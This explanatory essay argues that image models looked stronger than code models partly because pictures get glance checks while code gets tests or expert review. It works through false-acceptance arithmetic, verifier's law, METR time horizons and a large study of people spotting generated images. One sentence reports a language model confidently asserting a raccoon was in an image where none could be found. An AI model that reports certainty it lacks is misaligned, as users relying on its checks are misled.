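# Why generative models can look stronger on images than on code: how checking and evaluation shape perceived capability

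## The claim that AI draws better than it programs

Generative models learn from large collections of existing work and produce similar work on request. By the end of 2022, the public had wide access to image models such as DALL-E and Stable Diffusion, which turned written descriptions into pictures, and code models such as the one behind GitHub Copilot, which suggested lines of code to programmers as they wrote. Many observers concluded that AI was already good at pictures and still rather poor at programs. They may have been right about the models, but people also judge the two kinds of output differently. Anyone can judge a picture by looking at it, but to find out whether a program works, they have to run it or have enough training to read it. This difference alone could produce much the same impression.

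The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Nano Banana 2 Lite*, gives a small example of an appealing picture with obvious errors in its text. On 30 June he asked Nano Banana 2 Lite, the fastest and cheapest of Google's image models, for a scene in the style of the *Where's Waldo?* puzzle books in which the viewer has to find a raccoon holding a ham radio. The model produced a woodland festival crowded with animals, including the raccoon with its radio. Willison liked it better than anything the other Nano Banana models had given him in April, but the two banners over the festival read "FOREE'S FESTIVAL" and "FOREST FIVAL".

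The misspellings are part of the fun on a weblog, but a real festival would have to reprint a poster that contained them. If a code model had spelled one variable's name in two different ways, the program would probably have stopped with an error the first time anybody ran that line. A cheap model's spelling is poor evidence of what the best image models can do, but the example shows how much a viewer's verdict depends on what they want the picture for and how long they look at it.

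### The forecast of 2022

The infrastructure team at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) gave an unusually explicit statement of the 2022 view. In *Art Isn't Dead, It's Just Machine-Generated*, Appenzeller, Bornstein and colleagues (2022) promised to explain "Why AI models will replace artists long before they'll replace programmers".

The essay's main reason is that a program that is nearly right may be useless or dangerous. A person therefore has to check whatever the model writes, which takes nearly as much effort as writing the program, by the essay's estimate. Long Copilot suggestions save typing but leave more code than a user can comfortably check, while short ones save little. The essay cites studies that found productivity gains of about twofold or less, roughly what programmers had gained from earlier improvements in languages and tools. It also cites a study that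 used scenarios matching known high-risk weaknesses and found vulnerabilities in 40% of the generated code.

The essay argues that creative work often has no such strict requirements. A user can type a prompt and pick a picture from a dozen suggestions in under a minute. The essay estimates the computing cost at about a tenth of a cent per image and assumes that a person could make a custom photorealistic image in an hour for ten dollars, which is 10,000 times as much.

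That figure leaves out the cost of having a person choose among the images. At the same ten dollars an hour, a minute of choosing costs about 17 cents, while the dozen images cost 1.2 cents to make. Including that minute reduces the saving to something over fiftyfold, which is still far more than anyone was claiming for Copilot. Checking already made up most of the cost of making a picture in 2022, though it cost much less than checking a program.

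A more serious gap in the comparison is that the essay gives a measured fault rate for code but not for images. For images it gives prices, speeds and the authors' impressions, including those of Yoko Li, the team's cartoonist, whose style a model had picked up from 70 of her drawings. Nobody counted how many pictures failed to show what the prompt had asked for. Few may have failed, but a reader can't tell, so the essay doesn't establish whether the models make better images than code.

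Appenzeller and colleagues add a second argument that has little to do with checking. They suggest that recombining earlier art may be enough for most creative purposes, while the value of a software system often lies in a long tail of particular details and trade-offs that earlier systems don't contain. They admit that it is hard to be confident in any prediction when the field moves so fast, and they say they are not arguing that computers beat humans one to one.

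The authors are investors, and the essay closes by telling technology founders that generative AI is good news for them. Their firm makes money when start-ups find large markets, so it has some incentive to see them. That incentive is mostly a reason for caution about the word "replace", and it doesn't affect whether the point about checking is right.

### Three claims that the comparison runs together

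The claim that AI draws better than it programs could mean that more of its pictures than of its programs are acceptable. Counting acceptable outputs requires a standard, and the usual standards differ. Pictures often get a glance judgement (a person's verdict after looking for a few seconds, without tools or reference material). Programs more often get an execution check (running the program to see whether it behaves as required) or a close reading by an expert. If glance judgements miss more faults than these checks do, image models will have the higher perceived capability (how able they seem to people who see their output), whether or not their output meets the requirements more often.

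The claim that pictures are easier to check than programs is separate from the claim that AI draws better than it programs. Most pictures take little time, skill or equipment to check against their requirements, but some are hard to check. In an April 2026 test of OpenAI's image models, Willison could not find the raccoon in a crowded scene from the older gpt-image-1. Neither could Claude Opus 4.7, a language model that can read images, although its reply expressed certainty that there was one. Checking whether that picture meets the request is harder than checking whether a sorting program puts ten numbers in order. Programs vary at least as much in how hard they are to check. Reading a stranger's code is slow, while running it against existing tests may take seconds.

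The essay relies on both of these claims and moves between them rather freely, but one can be true without the other. A model might produce mostly sound programs that are tedious to check, or mostly faulty pictures that are easy to check but that people accept because they don't mind the faults.

The essay leaves out another claim, that ease of checking changes what models learn. If a machine can tell good output from bad without human help, developers can run the check millions of times and train the model on the results. People who work on AI sometimes call a version of this idea verifier's law. It favours code, because people can check a picture with little effort, but automated tests take even less and can run nonstop. So a difference in checking that made code models look weak in 2022 could also have helped make them strong a few years later.

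### How the models work and how people test them

The image models of 2022 mostly used a method called diffusion. During training, developers add random noise to pictures and the model learns to estimate what they added. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, guided by the prompt, until an image remains.

A code model, like the language models behind chatbots, learns to predict the next token, a short chunk of text such as a word or part of one. It learns this from a large body of text that includes public code, and it writes by predicting one token after another. Some image models now work in a similar way. In *Nano Banana can be prompt engineered for extremely nuanced AI image generation*, Willison relays the developer Max Woolf's explanation that OpenAI's gpt-image-1 and Google's Nano Banana also generate tokens in sequence and then decode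 them into a picture. Nano Banana uses 1,290 tokens per image, according to Woolf. How the two kinds of model produce output therefore explains less of the apparent gap in ability than it might have in 2022.

Code models can now also work as agents, which use tools in a loop. Copilot suggested code and left the rest to the programmer. An agent writes a file, runs the program, reads the error message and tries again, so it can check some of its own work before anybody sees the result. Image systems can also check their drafts by looking at them, but they have no error messages to work from.

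The simplest automatic check on code is a unit test, a short program that calls one piece of a larger program and compares the result with the correct one. Suppose a function should return the larger of two numbers. A unit test might give it 3 and 5 and check that it returns 5. A correct function passes, but so does a faulty one that always returns the second number. This is a false acceptance, in which a check passes a faulty output. A second test with 5 and 3 would catch the error. Good test suites contain many such cases, which are easy to run but take skill to write beforehand.

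A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, which lets people compare models with each other and over time. Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it make many attempts, rewarding each one, and making the kinds of attempt that earned more reward more likely. The reward can come from a test suite or from people's preferences. For pictures, much of it has to come from preferences, because no program can measure qualities such as whether a drawing of an owl is charming.

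### Image models and code agents in late 2026

In August 2022, Willison had a new hobby, "prototyping video games in 60 seconds" with DALL-E and GPT-3, an early language model. For one prototype, *Raccoon Heist*, GPT-3 supplied the concept and DALL-E supplied some art, but there was no game. Four years later to the day, he gave the contents of his old tweet to Claude Fable 5, running as a coding agent, to see whether it could build the entire game, and he thought it did a pretty good job. Andreessen Horowitz had forecast that programmers were much more likely to fill applications with generated art than artists were to build applications without programmers. The second possibility no longer looks remote, though a working game doesn't show which trade has lost more work to AI.

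The best image models have improved a great deal too. *Best AI Image Models 2026* (Rebules, 2026) describes tests in which thirteen production professionals compared the leading models for Everypixel, a company that sells image tools. Broken anatomy, gibberish lettering and wrong counts, such as four objects where the prompt asked for five, have become less common among the leading models. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 ranked above photographs overall, but it had no statistically clear advantage when the professionals compared the two directly. Everypixel has an interest in presenting generated images favorably, so it had less reason to report that they didn't clearly beat photographs.

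Image models now follow complicated requests that earlier ones would have got wrong. In April 2026 ChatGPT Images 2.0 drew a horse riding an astronaut who is riding a pelican on a bicycle, all in the right order. The picture also had an unrequested road sign reading "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS", and the astronaut had prehensile toes. In Willison's better-known pelican test, a language model has to draw the bird by writing code.

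Image models still render text unevenly. In December 2025 Willison judged the newest OpenAI and Google models usable for graphics with a lot of writing in them, although an infographic the OpenAI model made about one of his projects had the text "inc uding chaps" in a line about plugins. Some requirements are also hard to check by eye, even when they are easy to state. In September 2026 he had ChatGPT Images 2.5 add a thoughtful raccoon to a line chart. A viewer can easily judge the raccoon, but has to compare the redrawn line with the original to learn whether it still passes through the right values.

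Coding ability can be measured in units of time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a range of tasks, then fits a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the time the people needed. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) estimates the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that tracks newer models, has carried a notice since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks then in use. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update adds tasks that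 would take people far longer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still growing exponentially. On the original plot, the length of task that leading models could complete had doubled every four months.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not the time an agent spends on them. METR explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they finish, and that the people used for comparison come to each task as a new contractor would, without an employee's knowledge of the project. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so "half the time" does not mean an even chance on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take a person between 90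 minutes and three hours, an agent running it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

The exact time horizons are also less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in those times as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If that applied to o3, its true horizon could be anywhere from about 48 minutes to a little over four hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes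 to 5 hours. This is a reason to discount some of the early growth. But even the low estimate for o3 in 2025 is above 30 minutes, and 48 minutes of skilled work is far more than suggesting the next few lines of code.

Agents look weaker where no automatic check exists. METR asked models to design new evaluations and had its researchers score the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of them useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had moved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees.

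Some of this gap may come from the tasks, which are vaguer and need more background knowledge than a typical benchmark problem. But the scoring also matters. In follow-up work to its original study, METR found that agents perform substantially worse when scored on the quality of the whole result rather than by an algorithm alone.

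## How the cost of checking changes apparent skill

METR's finding that agents do worse when someone scores the whole result could reflect the agents, the scoring, or both. Scoring alone can make two equally skilled generators look very different if people only glance at one's output but check the other's carefully.

### Two equal generators

Suppose a generator meets the request on each attempt with probability *p*. Somebody checks every attempt, which takes time *c*. The check passes all the good attempts and, by mistake, a share *a* of the bad ones. The share of attempts that pass is then

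*A* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*a*

An output that passes takes 1/*A* attempts on average, so the checking time per accepted output is *c*/*A*, not counting generation time. The share of accepted outputs that are truly good is *p*/*A*.

Take an image generator and a code generator that both have *p* = 0.25. A viewer looks at each picture for 5 seconds and passes half of the bad ones, so *a* = 0.5 and 62.5% of the pictures pass. The viewer gets a picture that seems fine for every 8 seconds of checking, but only 40% of these pictures meet the request. An expert takes 15 minutes over each program and never passes a bad one. Only 25% of the programs pass, at an hour each, and all of them are good. (The figures are illustrative. Later sections give measured error rates.)

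Checking takes 450 times as long per accepted output for code as for images. The shorter image check accounts for a factor of 180, and the faults it misses account for the remaining 2.5. Only the missed faults change the success rate that users see. The code generator would have to produce good output 62.5% of the time to pass as often as the image generator. An image generator that produced good output only 10% of the time would still pass 55% of the time, more than twice as often as the code generator.

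A high pass rate can also mean that the viewer is easy to please. Someone who wants a funny woodland scene may notice the misspelled banners in Willison's festival picture and not mind them. Accepting the picture is then not a false acceptance, because the request didn't include correct spelling. The pass rate alone can't distinguish viewers who miss faults from viewers who don't mind them, since a viewer who never errs would also pass 62.5% of the pictures from a generator with *p* = 0.625. To tell the two apart, someone would have to point out the faults and ask whether the viewer still accepts the picture.

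### Trying again

Most people who use these models make several attempts and keep one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) generalizes the model above to checks that can also reject good attempts, with the user picking at random among those that pass. The chance of ending up with a good output rises with the number of attempts, but it never exceeds the share of accepted outputs that are good. That ceiling is 40% for pictures checked at a glance. The picture user has a 38% chance of getting a good output with three attempts and 40% with ten, while the code user has a 58% chance with three and 94% with ten.

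A careful viewer might do better by picking the best of the pictures that pass. Iyengar shows that the outcome then depends on how reliable the check is at the top of its range, where it may be more or less reliable than on average. This matters for curation, in which someone generates many outputs and shows only the best. Glancing at a dozen pictures takes one minute, about as long as Appenzeller and colleagues allowed for choosing a picture in 2022. A generator with *p* = 0.25 has a 97% chance of producing at least one good output in a dozen, so a user who judges pictures reliably could make it look almost faultless. Reviewing a dozen programs at 15 minutes each would take three hours.

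Unit tests impose a ceiling too, because they pass some faulty programs. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) tested models of varying ability on short programming problems, then ran a larger set of tests on the programs that had passed the standard ones. In many cases a weaker model with unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by a sufficiently strong one, because too many of its passing programs were faulty. Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that get past the tests rises with a model's ability. Both findings can be true because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but the ones it makes are harder to catch. So *a* depends on the generator as well as on the check.

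A model's usefulness depends partly on how much harm a false acceptance does. Stroebl and colleagues assigned a value of 1 to a correct program and a penalty between 0 and 8 to a faulty one that passed. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even when computing was free, and when the penalty was high enough it was best not to use a weak model. In the example above, 40% of accepted pictures are good and 60% are bad, so accepting pictures at a glance is worthwhile only if the loss from a bad one is less than two-thirds of the value of a good one. A bad picture on a blog does almost no harm, but a fault in a payment system can cost far more than the labor the model saved.

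The example also assumes that every request is equally hard, but real requests vary widely. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, solves problems in a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one right answer to 96% of them. Using the measured rates, Iyengar calculates that the figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

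Suppose the 25% average comes from equal numbers of easy requests, with a 45% success rate, and hard ones, with a 5% success rate. A user who retries each request until it passes now needs an average of 2 hours 47 minutes of expert time per program, up from an hour. For pictures checked at a glance, the average rises only from 8 seconds to 8.2. About nine in ten of the accepted pictures for hard requests are bad, but the viewer would scarcely notice that those requests were harder. So a lenient check can hide a model's weak spots as well as raise its overall score.

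Checks can also make a generator look worse than it is. If a test suite wrongly failed a fifth of the good programs, the code generator's pass rate would drop from 25% to 20%. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in the checks for a set of coding-agent tasks. Of these, 24 made the checks reject correct work and two made them accept incorrect work. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model.

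### When one fault spoils the whole

A program often works only if all of its parts do. Suppose a program has ten parts, the model gets each part right 95% of the time, and mistakes in different parts are independent. The model would score 95% if graded on each part separately, but only about 60% (0.95¹⁰) if graded on whether the whole program works.

People often judge pictures part by part, more than they do programs. A festival scene in which one of ten animals has an extra leg is still mostly good. The standard depends on the use, since a veterinary textbook couldn't print that picture and a program with one broken menu may still be useful. But if programs are usually held to a stricter standard, a code model can look much weaker than an image model that makes mistakes at the same rate.

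All-or-nothing scoring also makes improvement look sudden. When the success rate for each part rises from 95% to 99%, the share of ten-part programs that work rises from 60% to 90%. An agent could achieve this without writing better first drafts if it found and fixed four-fifths of its mistakes. This may explain some of the apparent leap in coding ability since 2022.

Assuming that mistakes are independent is probably too pessimistic. A model that misreads the request may get several parts wrong at once. When mistakes cluster, the same number of them affects fewer programs, so the share that works could be as high as 95%. But longer programs are less likely to work. If a program had a hundred independent parts, each with a 95% chance of being correct, it would have less than a 1% chance of working.

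A test suite that covers only five of the ten parts passes 77% of the programs, though only 60% work. It passes 44% of the broken programs, which makes it nearly as lenient as the 5-second glance.

### Checks by eye, by machine and by experts

Economists have used the cost of checking to explain which uses of AI caught on first. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) calculate this cost as the checker's wage multiplied by the time it takes to learn whether an output is right, divided by the checker's experience. A compiler takes milliseconds to report code that breaks the rules of the programming language, while a venture capital investment takes years to prove good or bad. Experts check faster than novices but earn higher wages, so their checks can still cost more.

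Catalini and colleagues argue that early adoption clustered around chat, images and short bursts of code because people could check all of these in seconds. This is an interpretation, and their paper is a theoretical model, but it groups short pieces of code with images. Appenzeller and colleagues had noticed the same difference between Copilot's short and long suggestions. Length may have mattered as much as whether the output was an image or code.

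People take a long time to read long programs, but a machine may be able to test them quickly. Suppose a test suite takes 5 seconds to run and passes 10% of bad programs. The table compares it with the two earlier checks, again with *p* = 0.25.

| Check | Time per attempt | Bad attempts passed | All attempts passed | Time per accepted output | Good share of accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
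| Glance at a picture | 5 seconds | 50% | 62.5% | 8 seconds | 40% |
| Test suite for a program | 5 seconds | 10% | 32.5% | 15 seconds | 77% |
| Expert review of a program | 15 minutes | 0% | 25% | 1 hour | 100% |

The last two rows describe the same code generator. With expert review, it looks slow and expensive next to the image generator. With the test suite, it delivers an accepted program every 15 seconds, using machine time rather than a person's, and an accepted program is almost twice as likely to be good as an accepted picture. The same generator could therefore have seemed poor to someone reading its code in 2022 and impressive to someone running tests on it later.

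The table leaves out the time it takes to write the tests. If that takes an hour, a user who wants one program saves no time compared with expert review, but a developer who runs the tests on a million attempts still spends only an hour writing them.

Many practitioners report that language models can write whole user interfaces from one prompt, but the models seem less popular for writing servers, the programs that answer requests behind the scenes. In *Verifiability is the Limit*, the programmer Alperen Keles suggests that this is because interfaces are easier to check. Checking an interface is "almost literally 'looking'", while checking a server requires someone to prepare test inputs, send them, perhaps create some temporary data, and compare the outputs with what they expected. Keles disputes the common explanation that models have a lot of public interface code to learn from, since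 server code is almost as common and has more structure.

Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI and Tesla researcher, has made a related point about tools for programmers. In *Karpathy Software 3.0 Talk*, a set of notes on one of his talks, lennxa paraphrases him as saying that graphical interfaces speed up checking because people can take in information visually instead of reading it.

Since interfaces and servers are both code, the gap in popularity can't come from a difference between making pictures and writing programs. But the evidence for the gap is anecdotal, and Keles warns that a shiny interface attracts attention that a server doesn't. He also notes that automated tests are easier to write for servers than for interfaces, which have been a problem to test for thirty years. Which is easier to check therefore depends on whether a person or a machine does the checking. People can check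 interfaces more easily than servers, and pictures more easily than code, while automated checks work better on servers and code.

A person still has to decide what the machine should test. Keles argues that AI can take over writing code but can only move checking to another level, because if an agent writes the tests, someone has to make sure they match what the user wanted. The amount of checking needed varies widely. For a website for a party among friends, looking at the page is enough, whereas Amazon's cloud division proves mathematically that its main storage service is correct.

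### Why a checkable task may be easier to learn

Checking may affect how good a model becomes, as well as how good it seems. Jason Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, takes a long time to solve but is easy to check once finished. Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as long to check as to do. Some take longer to check. In Wei's examples, fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and finding out whether a new diet is healthy takes longer than proposing it.

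Wei adds that people can make checking easier by doing some work in advance, such as writing test cases for a program or an answer key for a mathematics competition.

Verifier's law, as Wei states it, is that AI becomes easier to train on a task in direct proportion to how easy the results are to check. He lists five conditions that make a task verifiable in the relevant sense:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
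2. A check takes no more than a few seconds.
3. Many checks can run at the same time.
4. The result of the check follows the real quality of the solution closely.
5. It is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem by quality.

A program with a good test suite meets the first four conditions. A pass or fail result doesn't rank programs, but Wei points out that averaging over many examples gives a continuous score. Pictures are also quick to check, and they may be easier to rank than programs, since people can easily say which of two pictures they prefer. But people agree less about pictures, and judgements made at a glance are noisy. The greatest difficulty is running many checks at once. One person would need about 1,400 hours to make a million 5-second glances, while a thousand machines could finish a million 5-second test runs in under an hour and a half.

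Wei supports the law by noting that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and that these benchmarks were easy to verify. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because, by Wei's own account, virtually all popular benchmarks meet the first four conditions, so they contain few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. AI might also be improving at hard-to-check tasks without anyone having a good way to measure it. The law also requires comparing tasks that are equally hard to do, and pictures and programs differ in many ways besides how easy they are to check.

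Karpathy makes a similar argument in *Verifiability*, drawing on the history of computing. Traditional software automates tasks that a programmer can specify step by step, whereas AI can automate tasks whose results a machine can verify, because a model can practice them. Such a task must be resettable (the model can start again), efficient (the model can make many attempts), and rewardable (an automatic process can score each attempt). He expects AI to improve rapidly at these tasks and more slowly at creative and strategic work.

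He later qualified this in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), where he attributes uneven ability partly to what machines can verify and partly to what the AI companies care about. Code is valuable, so the companies build many training environments for it. Other tasks may be just as easy to verify, but nobody has built environments for them. If he is right, checkability can't explain all the progress in code since 2022, because companies have also had a strong commercial reason to work on it.

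Karpathy finds that the programs coding agents write usually run but are often bloated, repetitive and brittle. "It works, but it is gross," he says, and he suspects that training includes no reward for elegance, or not a good enough one. It is easy to test whether code runs but not whether it is elegant, and the models seem better at making it run. This is one programmer's impression, but it fits verifier's law better than a contrast between code and pictures does, because both qualities belong to the same piece of work and the commercial interest in them is more nearly equal.

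The second sentence of Wei's law predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. In a sequel to his essay, Keles offers prime factorization as a counterexample. Anyone can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them, but a wrong answer doesn't show how to improve, and mathematicians know of no pattern that a model could learn from practice. He concludes that a check needs to reveal progress as well as success. Wei's fifth condition partly covers this, because solutions to a factoring problem are hard to rank. By contrast, a developer or a training algorithm can build on a program that passes seven of ten tests.

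### Wentworth's objection

All of this seems to assume that checking is easier than doing, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. Much of the assumption's appeal comes from a question in computer science, whether P equals NP. NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are hard to solve. Wentworth replies that this supports only the much weaker claim that checking is easier than solving among problems that are easy to check.

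His counterexample is a program that halts, meaning it eventually stops. Writing one is easy, since a program that prints a word and ends will do. But no general method can determine, for every program, whether it halts.

Several commenters thought the example proved less than it seemed to. One compared it to ordering a pile of sand more than six inches tall. It is hard to confirm that a pile barely over six inches is tall enough, but the customer can ask for a taller one. Similarly, someone who receives a program they can't understand can send it back or require a proof along with it. Another commenter mentioned products of two primes, which are easy to produce but, when large, very hard to recognize. Checking is easy, though, if the producer also supplies the two primes.

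These replies work best when the person checking can insist on clear work. They don't fully answer another commenter's point, drawn from the example, that checking is hard when something must hold for every possible input, and harder still if someone may be trying to hide a fault. Peer reviewers can check a paper in less time than it takes to write one only because nobody expects them to catch every error.

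This problem is very common in software. The function from the previous section should return the larger of two numbers, but a version that returned zero whenever both numbers were negative would still pass the tests with 3 and 5 in either order. If each number can take 2⁶⁴ values, as is common, a machine testing a billion pairs a second would need about 10²² years to try them all. Keles recommends testing a general rule on random inputs, which catches common faults quickly. But if a fault affects one input in a thousand, a thousand random inputs have a 37% chance of missing it, and they would almost certainly miss a fault that depends on one particular value.

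Karpathy gives a more ordinary example from MenuGen, an app he built that adds pictures to restaurant menus. People signed in with a Google account and bought credits through the payment company Stripe. His agent matched purchases to accounts by email address, so customers who used different addresses for Google and Stripe might not have received what they paid for. A tester with only one address would not have noticed the bug.

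*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) places software between ordinary prose and mathematical proofs in how easily machines can check it. Unit tests are less comprehensive than proof checkers, which are programs that confirm every step of a proof. Stroebl and colleagues treat a proof checker as never accepting an incorrect proof. Someone still has to state the right theorem, as Keles points out, because a correct proof is of little use if it shows that a program does the wrong thing.

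Checking is much easier when someone points to a particular fault. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike says that people are not very good at finding all the bugs in a large codebase, but can judge far more easily whether a bug a model points out is real. This could considerably reduce the work of expert review. Confirming the reported bugs doesn't show that no others remain, though, and one of Wentworth's commenters objected that repeatedly fixing reported problems would never give users a reason to trust a model that finally reported none.

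Wentworth's objection is a good reason not to treat checking as easy in general. It is weaker against the explanation for the impression of 2022, which requires only that people could check pictures more easily than programs. If anything, it supports that premise, because a program has to work on inputs that nobody has looked at. It is stronger against the idea that machine tests settle whether code is good. The test suite in the table may miss only 10% of the faults that someone thought to test for, but a much larger share of the others.

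### What a viewer can miss in a picture

A picture takes no inputs, so all of it is visible on the screen. It doesn't change from one viewer to the next, as a program's behavior might for a customer with two email addresses. To that extent, Wentworth's objection doesn't apply to pictures.

But even when a viewer can see the whole picture, checking whether it meets the request can take work. Two hundred apples are much harder to count than five. Willison would have had to search the entire crowded gpt-image-1 scene to be sure it had no raccoon, but if someone had pointed to one, he could have confirmed it at once. Bugs in code are also easier to confirm than to rule out, though a picture has a limited area to search.

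Physical consistency is harder to check because viewers don't test it automatically. They may accept a room in which the shadows fall in two directions, or a mirror that shows an object from an impossible angle. Finding the fault can require tracing lines from objects to the light source. In a drawing of a gear train, the viewer has to work out which way each wheel would turn before noticing that the machine would jam.

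A second opinion also doesn't help much if most people overlook the same fault. Suppose each viewer has a 60% chance of missing it. If 101 viewers judged the picture independently and the majority decided, they would miss the fault about 98% of the time. Iyengar found a similar problem with language models as judges: a third of the wrong answers in a set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight models. More votes can also save good work that some judges would have rejected. They lower the proportion of accepted work that is good only if they increase false acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones.

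A picture may not contain the information a viewer needs to check its factual accuracy. A map can show a river in the wrong country, and a diagram of the heart can have two valves the wrong way round. Someone who doesn't know the anatomy could study the diagram for an hour without noticing the error. They would need a reference book or a cardiologist, and checking the picture could then take as long as the expert's 15 minutes with a program.

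## Experiments on people judging generated images

Most experiments on how well people check generated pictures test only whether they can tell AI-generated images from photographs. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, with 749,828 judgements from 50,444 visitors to a public website. Each visitor saw one image at a time, said whether it was real or AI-generated, and then learned the right answer.

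The researchers started from 149 photographs whose origins they had verified. They wrote prompts for similar scenes and made over 3,000 pictures with the 2024 versions of Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion. They kept the 450 that looked most like photographs. They consider a picture more photorealistic if people recognize it as generated less often.

The researchers excluded answers from visitors who failed to spot an obviously generated test image, and answers about pictures a visitor had seen elsewhere. They also left out every image that people classified correctly more than 90% of the time, which removed 68 generated pictures and four photographs. The results therefore describe pictures that had been selected twice for difficulty, and people would probably do better on a model's ordinary output.

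Even so, visitors correctly identified 76% of the generated pictures and 74% of the photographs. The rate of false acceptance was therefore 24%, about half of what the worked example in the previous section assumed for a glance. Of those who judged at least ten images, 34% got nine or more of their first ten right, compared with about 1% expected from guessing. But these visitors had come to the site to look for fakes, and someone scrolling past an advertisement probably misses more.

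### What a longer look finds

After a visitor's first five images, the website randomly limited how long each new one stayed on the screen.

| Viewing time | Generated pictures correctly identified | Pictures on which people did no better than chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 72% | 43% |
| 5 seconds | 77% | 30% |
| 10 seconds | 80% | 25% |
| 20 seconds | 82% | 17% |
| No limit | 82% | 17% |

(The paper describes the last column both as pictures "below random chance" and as pictures on which answers were consistent with guessing. The latter fits better. If people had scored below 50% on 43% of the pictures after one second, they would have needed at least 89% on the rest to average 72%.)

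Out of every 100 generated pictures, people miss 28 after one second and 18 with unlimited time, so haste explains about a third of the one-second misses. Going from five seconds to unlimited time lets them catch only five more, so on this question a five-second judgement is nearly as good as an unhurried one by the same person. An expert with a reference book might still find more.

Accuracy for photographs rose from 72% to 77% in the first five seconds and then stopped rising, perhaps because no amount of looking can prove that a picture has no faults.

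Viewing time made a larger difference for some pictures than it did on average. Visitors identified one generated picture 27% of the time after one second and 70% of the time after 20 seconds. For another, the figure rose from 44% to 82%. Whether a glance is enough to spot a generated picture depends a lot on what is wrong with it and where.

### Five kinds of fault

Kamali and colleagues sorted the faults they found into five kinds:

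- Anatomical implausibilities are errors in bodies, such as extra fingers, an overlong neck or limbs that merge.
- Stylistic artifacts include waxy skin, a cinematic gloss, and people who look pasted onto the background.
- Functional implausibilities are objects that couldn't work or that somebody is using wrongly. A guitar has slack strings, a backpack strap melts into a jacket, or the writing on a shirt is gibberish.
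- Violations of physics include shadows that fall in different directions and reflections that don't match the person in front of the mirror.
- Sociocultural implausibilities are scenes that would be very unlikely in real life, such as bathing suits at a funeral.

Longer viewing helped people most with functional faults. After one second, people correctly identified 55% of the pictures that contained a functional fault, compared with 59% for anatomical faults and 60% for stylistic ones. Between one second and unlimited time, accuracy improved by 18% for functional faults and 11% for each of the others. Functional faults often lie away from the main subject, and noticing one may require knowing, for example, how a tennis racket is strung. Of the 218 pictures that the researchers annotated, only 20 had physics faults and 12 had sociocultural faults, and the paper gives no viewing-time results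 for either type.

Functional faults are the closest equivalent in a picture to bugs in code, because they concern whether the thing shown would work. They were the most common kind of fault in the annotated pictures, at 59%, but only 21% of visitors' comments mentioned one. Anatomical faults appeared in 51% of the annotated pictures and 61% of the comments. These figures are not fully comparable, because the comments covered all the images while the annotations covered only those that people got wrong at least a fifth of the time. Still, viewers seem to check the people in a picture more carefully than the things around them.

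The type of scene made less difference. People correctly identified 73% of generated portraits, 77% of full-length pictures of one person, 76% of posed groups and 73% of candid groups. The researchers conclude that complex scenes are easier to detect because more can go wrong in them. Posed groups fit this conclusion, as only 3% of them were among the hardest tenth of pictures to detect, compared with 16% of portraits. But candid groups, the most complex type, were on average no easier to detect than portraits, possibly because the 90% rule had already removed the worst group pictures. Stable Diffusion was also so poor at generating groups that three-quarters of its pictures in the experiment were portraits.

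### What selection adds

The second phase of the experiment measured the effect of curation. Kamali and colleagues took 39 of their chosen pictures, reran each prompt at least 11 times, and put all 482 new pictures on the website. The chosen picture was harder to detect than the average new one for 35 of the 39 prompts, and harder than the best new one for 18. The chosen pictures were more convincing than 84% of the new ones.

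This is close to what perfect selection would achieve. The best of *k* equally promising pictures beats a fresh one with probability *k*/(*k* + 1), which is 84% when *k* is between five and six, and the team had kept about one picture in seven. They had improved their prompts along the way, so the match may be partly luck. But it suggests that people can pick out a model's most realistic pictures quite reliably by eye, as curation requires.

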